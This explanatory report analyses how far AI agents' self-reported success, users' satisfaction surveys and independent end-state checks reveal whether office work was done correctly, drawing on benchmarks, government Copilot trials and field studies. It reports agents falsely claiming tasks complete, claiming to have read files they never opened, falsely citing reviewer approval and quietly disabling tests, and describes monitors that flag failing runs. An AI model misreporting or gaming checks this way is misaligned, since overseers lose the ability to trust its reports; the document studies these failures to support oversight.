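The 97.0% automation rate counts the 926 of 955 documents that did not go to older text-recognition software or a manual web portal. It could include documents that a person corrected, because human review is part of the pipeline. Gosmar and Zenezini put the review rate at 15%. If that rate applies to the 926 documents, about 787 of them, or 82% of all 955, went through without human review.

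The accuracy figures are better evidence of correctness. Two people labelled each document, with a procedure for settling disagreements, and a document passed only if every required field was right. The subset contained five documents from each of 20 combinations of supplier and document type. This covers the variety well but gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones, so the accuracy over all 955 documents may differ from 98.5%. The 29 documents that left the pipeline were not eligible for scoring.

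The software alone got 7.5% of documents wrong. Human reviewers removed four fifths of those errors, raising accuracy from 92.5% to 98.5%. Some of that gain may have come from the revised instructions, since the paper does not separate the two effects. A later table puts the accuracy of "pure AI" at 85%, which would raise the human contribution from 6 to 13.5 percentage points. The paper does not explain the difference between 85% and 92.5%.

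A single pass over 100 documents, each scored right or wrong, also can't produce 92.5% or 98.5%, because the result has to be a whole percentage. An average over several passes could, but the paper doesn't describe any repeated passes.

Gosmar and Zenezini have both kinds of figure but blur the distinction between them. They compare their 97% automation rate favourably with the 85–95% *accuracy* of traditional systems, which relies on premise 2. They also call the 98.5% "consistent with" the 97.0%. Their own experiment shows why a system can complete most of its work without being correct. On the same 100 documents, a language model reading the files directly, without the other components, was right only 60% of the time, yet that version could still have kept 97% of documents in its pipeline.

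Accurate extraction does not guarantee a correct end state. A system could copy "Harrow Paper Ltd" correctly from an invoice, and the accounts program could still match it to a different company with Harrow in its name.

### What feasibility evidence is good for

A pilot like GraphFlow's can help somebody decide whether and how to expand a deployment. Its most useful number is probably the 88.90% at clinic γ, where about one patient in nine did not get a first order through the software. The paper links this low rate to complicated permissions across departments, a problem that test accounts with full permissions would not have revealed. A large hospital planning to adopt the system would know to sort out who may order what before it starts.

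Records of where runs break also help engineers decide what to fix. Wan and colleagues grouped their results by the main skill each task required. Excluding chains that no model passed, agents succeeded on 92.6% of tasks that involved carrying information from one call to the next, 86.1% of those that involved renewing an expired login, and 80.5% of those that involved choosing among similar-looking services. An engineer with comparable figures from a real office would start by improving how agents choose among similar-looking services.

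Feasibility evidence also covers cost, but projected costs deserve more suspicion than measured ones. In the same tests, the average cost of a run on the longest chains ranged from $0.004 to $0.17 across models. Gosmar and Zenezini project that their system would cut the staff needed to process 100,000 invoices a year from 23 to seven, five of whom would review flagged documents. But at the reported 45 seconds per review, 15,000 reviews would take less than 190 hours a year, a small part of one person's job. Gosmar and Zenezini attribute the staffing to overheads beyond direct processing, and nearly all of the projected cost of review depends on those overheads.

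*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists what a full account of an agent's value to an organisation would include: setup and supervision, corrections and rework, maintenance, and the expected harm from errors. An organisation can't estimate that harm from the number of completed runs alone, because it also needs to know how many of them were wrong.

A completion rate can overstate feasibility if it comes from the wrong signal. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps running after losing its data source, and recommends monitoring whether evidence still arrives as well as whether the program is running. For repairs, the paper recommends recording the diagnosis, proposed change, action and verified recovery separately. In an accounts department, that would mean one field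 for "entry posted" and another for "entry checked against the invoice", with the second left blank until somebody has done the check.

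## How far an agent's own report of success can be trusted

When nobody checks an agent's work, the main evidence that a finished run is correct is the agent's own report, either its final message or a status it has set. The status often adds nothing to the message. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) found that 13 of 17 widely used frameworks for building agents normally end a run on a signal from the model. They also read the source code of OpenHands, a coding agent, which marks a run as finished whenever the model replies with text and no tool call, although it has a separate status for stuck runs.

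### What makes a report informative

Someone who reads a report of success wants to know the claim precision, the share of runs reported as done that are correct. It depends on how often the agent's work is correct in the first place, and on two further quantities:

- P(done | correct), the share of correct runs that the agent reports as done
- P(done | wrong), the share of wrong runs that the agent reports as done

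Suppose an agent enters 100 invoices and gets 80 right. It reports 90% of the right entries (72) and 90% of the wrong ones (18) as done, so 72 of its 90 reports of success, or 80%, are correct. A manager who knew the agent's record would have expected 80% without reading any reports. If the agent had reported only two of the 20 wrong entries as done, 72 of its 74 reports, or 97%, would have been correct.

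Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all runs that are correct. Bayes' rule then gives the claim precision *q*:

*q* = *b* × P(done | correct) / [*b* × P(done | correct) + (1 − *b*) × P(done | wrong)]

The top line is the share of all runs that are both correct and reported as done, and the bottom line is the share reported as done, correct or not. Dividing *q* by 1 − *q* gives a simpler form:

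*q* / (1 − *q*) = *b* / (1 − *b*) × P(done | correct) / P(done | wrong)

A report of success therefore multiplies the odds that a run is correct by the last fraction, called the likelihood ratio. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, *q* equals *b*, and the report carries no information. This happens, for example, when an agent reports success every time.

### Two agents on 361 desktop tasks

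*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports enough counts to apply this test. Its controlled experiment ran two agents on 361 tasks from OSWorld. In this benchmark, agents operate ordinary desktop programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an email client, and software checks the results. The stronger agent used the model qwen3.7-plus in a harness with separate planning and execution stages, and the weaker one used a small open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

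| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (base rate) | 290 of 361 (80.3%) | 113 of 361 (31.3%) |
| Runs reported as done | 331 | 214 |
| Wrong runs among these | 64 | 118 |
| P(done \| correct) | 267 of 290 (92.1%) | 96 of 113 (85.0%) |
| P(done \| wrong) | 64 of 71 (90.1%) | 118 of 248 (47.6%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.02 | 1.79 |
| Claim precision | 80.7% | 44.9% |

The stronger agent's claim of success is almost no evidence that a run was correct. Runs with the claim were correct 80.7% of the time, compared with 80.3% of all runs, and with only 71 failures a difference that small could easily be luck. A missing claim was hardly a warning either, since 23 of the 30 runs without one were correct. A separate component rightly refused 20 impossible tasks before work began, and these probably make up most of the 23. Even with these refusals excluded, correct runs were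 only 1.10 times as likely as failed runs to include a claim of success.

The weaker agent's claims of success were wrong more often than right, but they were more informative than the stronger agent's because it claimed success on fewer than half of the tasks it failed. A larger share of the stronger agent's claims were correct only because it succeeded more often.

The length of a run was a better guide to success than the agent's own claim. The stronger agent's claims were right 88% of the time when it finished within ten steps, but only 41% of the time when it took more than fifty. CURA is a monitor that uses signs of this kind, including repeated actions and phrases such as "not working" in the model's reasoning. At one setting, it raised an alarm on 42.3% of failed runs and 6.6% of successful ones. A run that goes wrong quickly and smoothly shows few such signs, and CURA missed all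 three failures in word-processor documents.

Kumar and colleagues also count 142 admissions of failure by the weaker agent and none by the stronger one, and conclude that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble. The evidence for this is weak, because the weaker agent hit the 100-step limit in 147 runs, the same as the number of runs without a claim. Most of its "admissions" may therefore be runs that the limit cut off.

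The stronger agent's prompt contained contradictory instructions. The agent was supposed to call a "fail" tool as soon as it thought a task was infeasible, but a later instruction was to keep that tool for unrecoverable errors and not to second-guess the earlier feasibility check. That check wrongly classed seven impossible tasks as feasible. In four of them, the model correctly concluded in its reasoning that the task was impossible, but the agent still reported success. With a different prompt, the agent might have admitted failure more often.

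### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

Other studies have measured the second probability, P(done | wrong), on much larger sets of runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed existing test records from two benchmarks. In one of them, AppWorld, agents run errands in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. Software checks the resulting data, and the agent records its own status as "success" or "fail" in a separate field.

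Advani found that agents reported "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs in which they set a status (75.8%). The share ranged from 67% to 89% across four models that are now old, including GPT-4o. These figures cover only the two agent designs that sometimes reported "fail". Advani excluded the other two designs because they reported "success" every time they set a status.

In Advani's totals, the same two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 589 of those claims were correct, a claim precision of 29%. By comparison, 24% of all runs with a status succeeded. All 454 runs that the designs marked "fail" had failed.

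The second benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and covers newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents set no status in this benchmark, so Advani sorted the closing messages of 1,730 failed runs by their wording. Phrases like "successfully" or "all set" counted as a claim of success, unless the message also contained an apology, a refusal or a handover to a person. The rule classified 36% of the failures as false successes, 44% as honest and the rest as unclear. A manual check of 200 messages from the first two groups agreed with the rule 91.5% of the time.

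The share of false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. So the overall range of 13% to 89% combines two benchmarks that tested different models and used different ways of deciding whether an agent had claimed success.

An agent can also misreport its work even when the result is correct. Suppose a manager asks an agent to check 40 contracts for one that expires this month. The agent opens 31, finds the contract and writes that it has reviewed all 40. The answer is right, but the manager should not assume that the other nine were reviewed.

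Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested for this kind of falsehood with the benchmark OverclaimBench in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Twelve models reviewed sets of files in five scenarios, such as turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief or auditing a billing program for security flaws. The files fit within each model's context window, and the researchers prompted each agent to describe how it had scoped its review. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

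By that lenient standard, agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The reports on these incomplete reviews divided as follows:

| Report on an incomplete review | Share |
|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

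Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more, 76.8%, but the admission gave their readers a warning.

### Where false reports come from

The simplest explanation for a false report of success is that the model that misread the request also wrote the report, usually from the same text and with the same misunderstanding. In one document-editing task from Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the agent planned its edits on wrong assumptions about the required style, then made those edits properly. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. With the right content, the same execution stage scored 0.99, and nothing in the agent's behaviour distinguished the two runs.

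Asking an agent to confirm its report of success may not expose a false one. Wang and colleagues collected 820 cases in which a model had wrongly reported a task as completed, then asked it directly what stage the task had reached. All 820 answers were again "completed". Deleting the earlier report from the conversation made almost no difference, so the models were not simply repeating what they had already written.

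Tool output can also omit what a tool did not do. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research agent deployed at the Pilsudski Institute, an archive in New York. The archive held 4,772 matching documents for the year 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20 and began its reply with "Found 20 document(s)". The agent could not see the limit. An accounts agent would be in the same position if its ledger program returned the first 50 unpaid invoices without indicating that there were more.

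Jeffries measured the effect of such wording in a controlled experiment. Three models answered questions using tool results, either in their original wording or in a clearer version that stated the limits and sometimes added instructions on how to treat them.

| What the original wording left out or misstated | Unsupported claims, original wording | Unsupported claims, clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
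| How much of a document the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many results there were in total | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

Clearer wording did little to fix the last problem. The models kept presenting a document's number as the number of a scanned page, even when the label named the right system. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the distinction between the two numbers. The cases came from known defects, so the percentages measure how damaging the wording can be, not how common such wording is.

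A second model that checks the agent's report against the tool output will miss the same errors. For the first three kinds of defect, Jeffries showed three checking models a false answer. They accepted it in all 90 verdicts with the original wording and rejected it in all 90 with the clearer wording.

Agents may also mistake a submitted request for a completed one. This can happen when Microsoft's mail interface returns the code "202 Accepted", or when a step passes to another person or system. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of handover with scripted scheduling and customer-support tasks. A typical task might be to move a meeting and then notify the participants. After the first step, each model had to label the task's stage, and the correct label was always that work remained.

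In the ordinary version, 6.2% of replies wrongly labelled the task "completed". In the altered version, the researchers removed the tool needed for the second step and added a note assigning that step to another system. The rate of false completion rose to 64.4%, although the task was just as unfinished as before. This rate rose for all nine models, by 9 to 88 percentage points.

Part of the increase arose because the models often gave no label in the ordinary version. But even among replies with a label, the share marked "completed" rose from about 20% to 85%. In a follow-up experiment that varied the two changes separately, each contributed to the increase. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may take "completed" to mean that it has nothing left to do itself. That is reasonable to report, but an employee who reads it as "the participants know about the new time" will be wrong.

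Training is a more speculative cause. Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that a grader rates highly, and Smyth and colleagues suggest that a grader who sees only the final message may prefer a confident summary to one that lists gaps. They also suggest that if finishing a task and claiming to finish it always went together in training, the model would not have learned to distinguish them. They did not test either idea.

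There is some evidence that agents overstate their success because training rewards them for appearing to succeed. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded models for honestly admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came later, but 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. Either this training did not carry over to long file reviews or the overclaiming has another cause.

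### Mistake or deception

None of these rates separates mistakes from deception. An agent that reads "Found 20 document(s)" and reports 20 documents is mistaken, because nothing it has seen contradicts the figure. If an agent claims to have read a file it never opened, its own record contradicts the claim. Even that doesn't prove deception, because the agent may have lost track of which files it opened. To deceive, it would have to notice the discrepancy and hide it on purpose. Smyth and colleagues deliberately left intent out of their definition. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception, but they did not test agents that were trying to evade a monitor.

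Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it, which is hard to explain as forgetting.

Claim precision is the same whether the false reports are mistakes or lies, but the remedies differ. Clearer tool output can prevent mistakes, but it won't stop an agent from hiding something it has noticed.

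### When a report deserves more trust

Some agents report quite accurately. Wang and colleagues also had models label the stage of the task at the end of each message to the customer in the telecom part of τ²-bench. They worked out the true stage by replaying each conversation in a fresh copy of the system. GPT-6 Astra never reported completion at any of the 956 points where the task was unfinished, so its reports of completion were always right. A user could have relied on them far more than on the claims of Kumar and colleagues' stronger agent. But GPT-6 Astra was excessively cautious, reporting completion at only 65 of the 135 points where the task was finished and describing the task as unfinished at the rest.

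At the end of a task, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 both recognised about 64% of the finished ones. However, the researchers had defined the status labels and required one in every message, and agents may be less careful in a free-form closing message. Formatting also matters. GPT-6 Astra put each reply inside a software wrapper that the study's strict parser rejected, so a harness using the same parser would have found no valid labels.

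Prompts and interfaces can make agents' reports more accurate. Clearer tool wording helps, and letting the user check the result independently may help too. In Advani's data, agents reported success in only 3% of failed tasks in the telecom setting, where the simulated customer could check the state of the service, against 45% or more in the airline and shop settings. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because only one setting allowed such checks, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

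Simply asking agents to be honest or thorough has had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues asked models directly what stage a task had reached, the models answered correctly in 98% of 2,654 trials. Most of these trials came after a model had left out its report. But the correct answer was always that the agent still needed information. Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. The agents then read more files, but for every model tested, at least 83% of the reports on reviews that were still incomplete remained misleading.

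### What carries over to an office

All this evidence comes from controlled tests, except Transluce's 2% and the defects in the archive's search tool, so the rates do not predict what would happen in an office. Smyth and colleagues made their scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. Transluce's 2% does not transfer to an office either, because it concerns programming and counts only severe cases. It is also a share of all sessions, while the other studies give shares of failures. If one session in ten had failed, 2% of sessions could be a fifth of the failures.

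The mechanisms are more likely to apply elsewhere, since they depend on ordinary features of office work: ledger programs and mailboxes cap their search results, and approvals pass from one person to another. An organisation can check what its own tools return for unstated limits before it has any data on success rates.

The same arithmetic applies to routine work, where high claim precision can be misleading. Suppose an agent gets 95% of invoices right and reports success at the same rates as Kumar and colleagues' stronger agent. Its claim precision will also be about 95%. But of 1,000 invoices, 50 will be wrong, and the agent will report about 45 of those as done, so someone will have to check the ledger itself to find them.

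To measure how informative its agent's reports are, an organisation needs the reports from some runs it knows to be correct and some it knows to be wrong. Known failures alone give only the rate at which the agent claims success when it is wrong. If that rate is 90%, the reports could be worthless or slightly useful, depending on how often the agent also claims success when it is right.

An agent's admissions of failure should be taken seriously even where its claims of success should not. In Advani's AppWorld data, every such admission was justified. Following them up takes little time because there are usually few. With a cautious model like GPT-6 Astra, though, many tasks reported as unfinished will in fact be complete, so a clerk should check the ledger before re-entering an invoice that the agent reported as unfinished.

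## What users' reports add

Users can give a second opinion on an agent's work because they know what they wanted and took no part in producing the result. But a user who has read only the agent's final message may repeat any mistakes in it. In the Harrow example, the employee would probably have been satisfied for a month.

### What a user can judge

Users can report what they did with a result, such as whether they sent a draft email, rewrote half of it or threw it away. They also know what they meant by the request, which can make them better judges than a fixed test. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play users who gave agents tasks on copies of real websites. One simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price before an offer went to a freelancer. The agent stopped before sending the offer, so the run failed the software check, but the user rated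 it 5 out of 5. The user was right, because the check didn't account for the extra condition.

Users can't report errors they haven't noticed, and how many they notice depends on how carefully they check. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) covers a British trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. When the department asked users whether they had ever encountered false information presented as fact, 43% said no and 22% said yes. The 43% could include both people whose results were all accurate and people who never checked. For 51% of the emails they wrote with Copilot, users reported spending less time checking than they would have without it.

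Omissions are especially hard to notice. Someone who missed a meeting and reads an AI summary of it has little chance of spotting a decision that the summary leaves out. *One note in three* (2026), a paper on AI tools that draft medical notes, cites a test of two products in which omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

Another reason time saved is difficult to report is that users have to guess how long a task would have taken without the tool, even if they know roughly how long it took with it.

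### Three government trials of Copilot

Three British government trials of Copilot show how much a time-saved figure depends on who answers and how the evaluators calculate it. Two of the reports are the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which covers 12 organisations, and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026).

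All three trials used versions from late 2024 or early 2025, so their figures are a poor guide to current tools. Copilot also had limited agent functions and mostly produced drafts and summaries that a person read before using. Users of an agent that writes directly to a ledger may see much less of its work.

| | Government Digital Service | Department for Work and Pensions | Department for Business and Trade |
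|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 3,549 | 1,000 |
| Who answered | 7,115 users | 1,716 users (48%) and 2,535 non-users (27%) | 300 users (32%) |
| Method | One survey | Surveys of users and non-users | One-week diaries, plus observed tasks |
| Reported saving | 26 minutes a day | 19 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost per task |

In the cross-government trial, users chose a range for the time they saved each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial had no comparison group, and nobody checked the work. Users rated their satisfaction at 7.7 out of 10.

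The people who answered the survey were probably keener on Copilot than the average licence holder. Only 2% of them had not used it, whereas the usage data showed about 20% of licence holders inactive over a 30-day period. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average saving across all 20,000 licences would be about nine minutes. That assumption is extreme, but the survey can't rule out an average well below 26 minutes.

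The Department for Work and Pensions improved on this design by also surveying staff without licences. It compared how long the two groups reported spending on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. However, it had no measurements from before the trial, and it gave licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues rather than allocating them at random. The licence holders were much more interested in AI than the comparison group.

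The raw difference between the groups was 10 minutes. Adjusting for age, grade, job and similar factors barely changed it, but adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19 minutes. The department suggests that people keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide some of the saving. That is possible, but the survey asked people to recall their initial interest after they had used Copilot for months, and someone who had come to like it might remember being interested from the start. The 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates, 7 to 12 minutes and 17 to 22 minutes, do not overlap, so adjusting for interest matters more than the sampling error.

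The 19 minutes is also an average per task, not a daily total, so it is not comparable with the cross-government figure of 26 minutes. The estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching, and they add up to 155 minutes a day. Yet when the department asked users directly how much time they saved per day, only 30% claimed more than an hour. Applying the Government Digital Service's midpoint method to those answers gives about 37 minutes. The same evaluation therefore supports figures of 19, 37 or 155 minutes, depending on the calculation.

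Users also had a reason to give generous answers, since 77% of those surveyed said they were extremely interested in keeping their licences. The Department for Work and Pensions acknowledges that this interest, and a general tendency to agree with positive statements, may have influenced their answers about time. Its finding on quality has the same weakness because it measured people's satisfaction with their own work, which users scored about half a point higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale.

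The Department for Business and Trade asked users to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, but volunteers wrote 82% of the diaries. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, but with only about 54 diaries from randomly chosen staff, it could have missed a modest difference.

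The diaries also asked whether users had used the result and whether they would have done the task without Copilot. If either answer was no, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6 hours, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. These corrections are probably the most reliable part of the calculation, because they depend on what users did. The main estimate still depends on a guess. Some users also entered minutes where the diary asked for hours, though the evaluators removed the cases they identified.

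### Observed tasks beside the diaries

The Department for Business and Trade was concerned that the diaries might be biased, so it also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A marker scored the results out of 5 without knowing which came from Copilot users. The table compares the average scores with what users reported in their diaries.

| | Emails | Slides | Spreadsheet analysis |
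|---|---|---|---|
| Diaries: satisfied with Copilot | At least 74% | 54% | At least 74% |
| Diaries: time saved per task | 12 minutes | None | 36 minutes |
| Observed time, with / without Copilot | 7:30 / 7:43 | 10:47 / 18:30 | 25:01 / 20:33 |
| Accuracy, with / without | 4.3 / 4.0 | 1.5 / 5.0 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Quality, with / without | 4.7 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

For emails, the results roughly agree with the diaries, although the observed saving was only 13 seconds. Copilot users made their slides almost eight minutes faster, but the slides were much less accurate. This would have looked like a success in a survey about time alone. On spreadsheets, the observed Copilot users were slower and less accurate, while diary users reported satisfaction in most of the entries for data analysis and claimed an average saving of over half an hour per entry.

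Copilot did better in a fourth task, summarising reports. Its users took less than a third of the time and scored higher on both accuracy and quality.

Only three people with Copilot and three without did the spreadsheet and slide tasks, so one person who was bad at Excel could account for much of the gap between the averages. The slides presented the results of the spreadsheet analysis, so a mistake in the analysis could lower both scores. Three whole-number scores cannot average 1.5, so either the marker gave half marks or some results went unscored.

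The observed tasks can't show that bias had little effect on the time savings. They involved too few people, and the evaluation's findings section describes the results for two of the four tasks, spreadsheets and slides, as conflicting with the diaries. Its conclusion nevertheless describes the trends as similar, which it takes to suggest that bias had little effect. The observed tasks do show why someone needs to examine the work as well as ask about it.

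### Satisfied users and failed tasks

Controlled experiments show more clearly how satisfaction relates to correctness. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) asked three people to rate 150 conversations from τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark. The raters did not know whether the agent had completed the customer's task. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfactory, compared with 57.3% of all the conversations. A satisfactory rating therefore gave almost no information about whether the agent had succeeded, as was true of the stronger agent's claims in Kumar and colleagues' experiment.

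The raters were a panel rather than real customers, who might eventually notice that a refund hadn't arrived. At the end of a conversation, though, a real customer often has no more information than the panel had. Bodhwani and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each task was resolved, giving it the tool calls and the customer's goal. Of the conversations it accepted as resolved, 20% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all those it judged. A second version, which saw neither and rated only how the conversation felt, was little better than chance at telling successes from failures. The two versions were asked different questions, so some of the difference may come from the instructions.

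Users can change their minds about whether a task was done when they see the end state. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, simulated users initially believed the task was done in 56% of 800 failed runs that required an action on a website. After they saw what had changed on the site, the figure fell to 27%. Some of these beliefs were not mistakes, because some of the "failed" runs were stops that the user had asked for. False reports by the agent also seemed to affect users' beliefs. Among 205 runs that lost marks for other reasons, users believed the task was done in 55% of those with a misleading final message and 41% of the rest.

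People can miss an agent's errors even when they are looking for them and have the evidence available. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each. In one study, participants judged an agent's answers using a summary of its work, with screenshots and the full record available. When the answer was wrong, they recognized this in 39% to 65% of trials, depending on the type of summary. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. In another study, a participant read in an agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping basket and believed this, although the browser showed only two.

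In the third study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. Giving staff a better summary of each run may therefore make them more confident in their approvals without making those approvals more accurate.

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest field evidence. Eight blind people used an agent on their own computers for three weeks, giving it 1,258 commands in Word, Excel and other desktop programs. Four annotators examined the recorded screens and actions and judged 52.5% of the commands successful, about 34% partly complete and 13% failed. In one failure, the agent wrongly told the user that Word had no setting for custom margins, so a user who relied on that message would have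 blamed Word.

The main results include interviews with participants but no user ratings of individual commands, so they can't show how often people were satisfied with failed work. They also cover only the tasks participants chose to attempt, and some participants had stopped trying kinds of tasks that had failed before. Nobody appears to have published a field study of office agents that compares users' ratings with independent checks of the same runs.

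### Using what users report

High satisfaction is good evidence that people want to keep a tool, and reported time savings are weaker evidence that it speeds up their work. Neither can be used to calculate how often the results are correct. Low satisfaction does not necessarily mean that the tool failed, either. Li and colleagues found that about a quarter of the ratings were 3 out of 5 or lower for runs that met every requirement of the original task.

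Users' reports can even overstate the time saved. Suppose an agent saves an employee ten minutes on each of 100 invoices, and the employee reports a saving of 1,000 minutes. If five of the entries are wrong and each takes the accounts team three hours to fix, the corrections take 900 minutes and the net saving is only 100 minutes. The employee's report could still be honest, because the accounts team fixes the errors later and the employee may not know about them.

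Specific reports of what people did are more useful than ratings. If users correct the supplier field on 30 of 1,000 invoices, and their corrections are right, at least 30 entries were wrong. The true number may be much higher, but an engineer can investigate those 30. Customers' later behavior can also help. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment on AI assistance for customer-service staff at Alibaba, measures quality subjectively by customers' ratings and objectively by their repeat contacts.

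An organisation that surveys its users could therefore ask whether they used the result, what they changed and whether they opened the record itself.

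## Independent checks of the result

A user who checks a ledger entry against the invoice provides more than an opinion of the agent's work, because the check can reveal a wrong entry even when the agent and its tools reported no problem and the user was satisfied. How much the check proves depends on what the user looks at and who decided what counts as correct.

### What makes a check independent

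An independent check uses information that the agent did not write or select. In the Harrow run, the invoice provided such information, unlike the agent's final message.

An independent check also needs a criterion set before anyone sees the result, because a finished entry tends to look reasonable. Offices rarely know the right answer in advance, but they can set a rule. For an invoice, the rule might be that the supplier, amount and due date must match the document and no other record may have changed.

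The checker should have no stake in the answer. If the checker is a program, this applies to whoever wrote it, because a supplier that writes the test for its own agent can leave out the hard cases. A clerk with 200 approvals to finish before lunch also has a stake, because approving a result is quicker than questioning it.

Many everyday checks meet these conditions only in part:

| Check | Different information? | Criterion fixed beforehand? | No stake? |
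|---|---|---|---|
| The same model rereads its work | No | Only if somebody supplies one | Doubtful |
| A second model reads the transcript | Very little | Only if somebody supplies one | Usually |
| A clerk approves the agent's summary | No | Rarely | Depends on the workload |
| A clerk compares ledger and invoice, using a checklist | Yes | Yes | Usually |

Having a model reread its own work is a weak check because the model usually keeps its original misunderstanding. A second model may not share that misunderstanding, but the transcript it reads still lacks any information the tools left out. Such omissions misled Jeffries' checking models. The clerk who reads the summary can't see that information either, and has less to read than the second model.

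The information available to the checker matters more than whether the checker is a person or a model. A new instance of the agent's own model with access to the ledger and the invoice would be a better check than an experienced accountant who has only the summary, although it might misread the invoice in the same way the agent did.

### Comparing the end state with the required one

The most direct method works on the records themselves:

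1. Save a copy of the records before the run.
2. Write down what they should contain afterwards.
3. When the run ends, read the records directly, without going through the agent.
4. List every difference from the required state: wrong values, missing changes and unwanted extra ones.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used this method in a controlled experiment called ThinkingBox. They wrote 507 workflows for five invented companies: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank and a consulting firm. A language model played the customer or employee, and each agent attempted each workflow 20 times from the same starting records. Software then compared the final database with the required one.

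In one run, an insurance customer asked for more time to pay $210. The agent confirmed her identity and looked up her history, which showed two extensions in the past year, the most that company policy allowed. It granted a third, closed the ticket and sent her a summary with the new due date. Every tool call succeeded, and only the comparison with the required state, which contained no new extension, revealed the mistake.

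Such runs were common. Across 12 models, 79,853 of 121,680 runs failed, and most of the failures looked like finished work:

| Outward signs of a finished run | Share of failed runs with these signs |
|---|---|
| A final message that marked the work as done and asked no question | 84.9% |
| The same, plus at least one call that changes records | 80.9% |
| The same, plus no error in the last tool result | 67.2% |

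The last row excludes runs such as one in which an employee asked for write access to a program. The tool refused the request because he already had read-only access, but the agent told him it had updated his access.

These are shares of failures, so they don't directly give the chance that a finished-looking run is wrong, but the counts set a minimum. Even if all 41,827 successful runs had shown every sign in the table, 56% of the runs with those signs would still have been wrong. That figure pools strong and weak models. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 66.5% of its runs, so a company using it would have seen a smaller share of wrong results among its finished-looking runs.

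Unwanted changes, such as a duplicate ticket or an edit to an unrelated record, appeared in 43.3% of the failures. A check that looks only for the required change can miss these, so the check has to cover the other records too.

An end-state check can miss errors in what the agent tells the user. In 477 of the 507 workflows, the software did not examine those messages, so a run with the right records and a false message would pass. The check also depends on somebody having written down the right requirement. In another run, a simulated customer asked about the status of her ticket for a missing parcel. The agent found the ticket and described it accurately, and the customer replied that this solved her problem. The run failed because company policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold. That result is fair from the company's point of view, although few customers would call the run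 a failure.

Li and colleagues also excluded workflows with several defensible outcomes, which an office can't do. They gave each run its own copy of the database. In a live ledger, other staff make entries while the agent works, so a before-and-after comparison shows everyone's changes, and somebody has to work out which were the agent's.

### A wrong date and a wrong customer

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real business programs filled with mostly invented data. In one task, the agent had to approve an employee's expense claim for 10,350, enter a bill dated 20 March 2026 and a payment in an accounting program, and record the job as done in a customer database.

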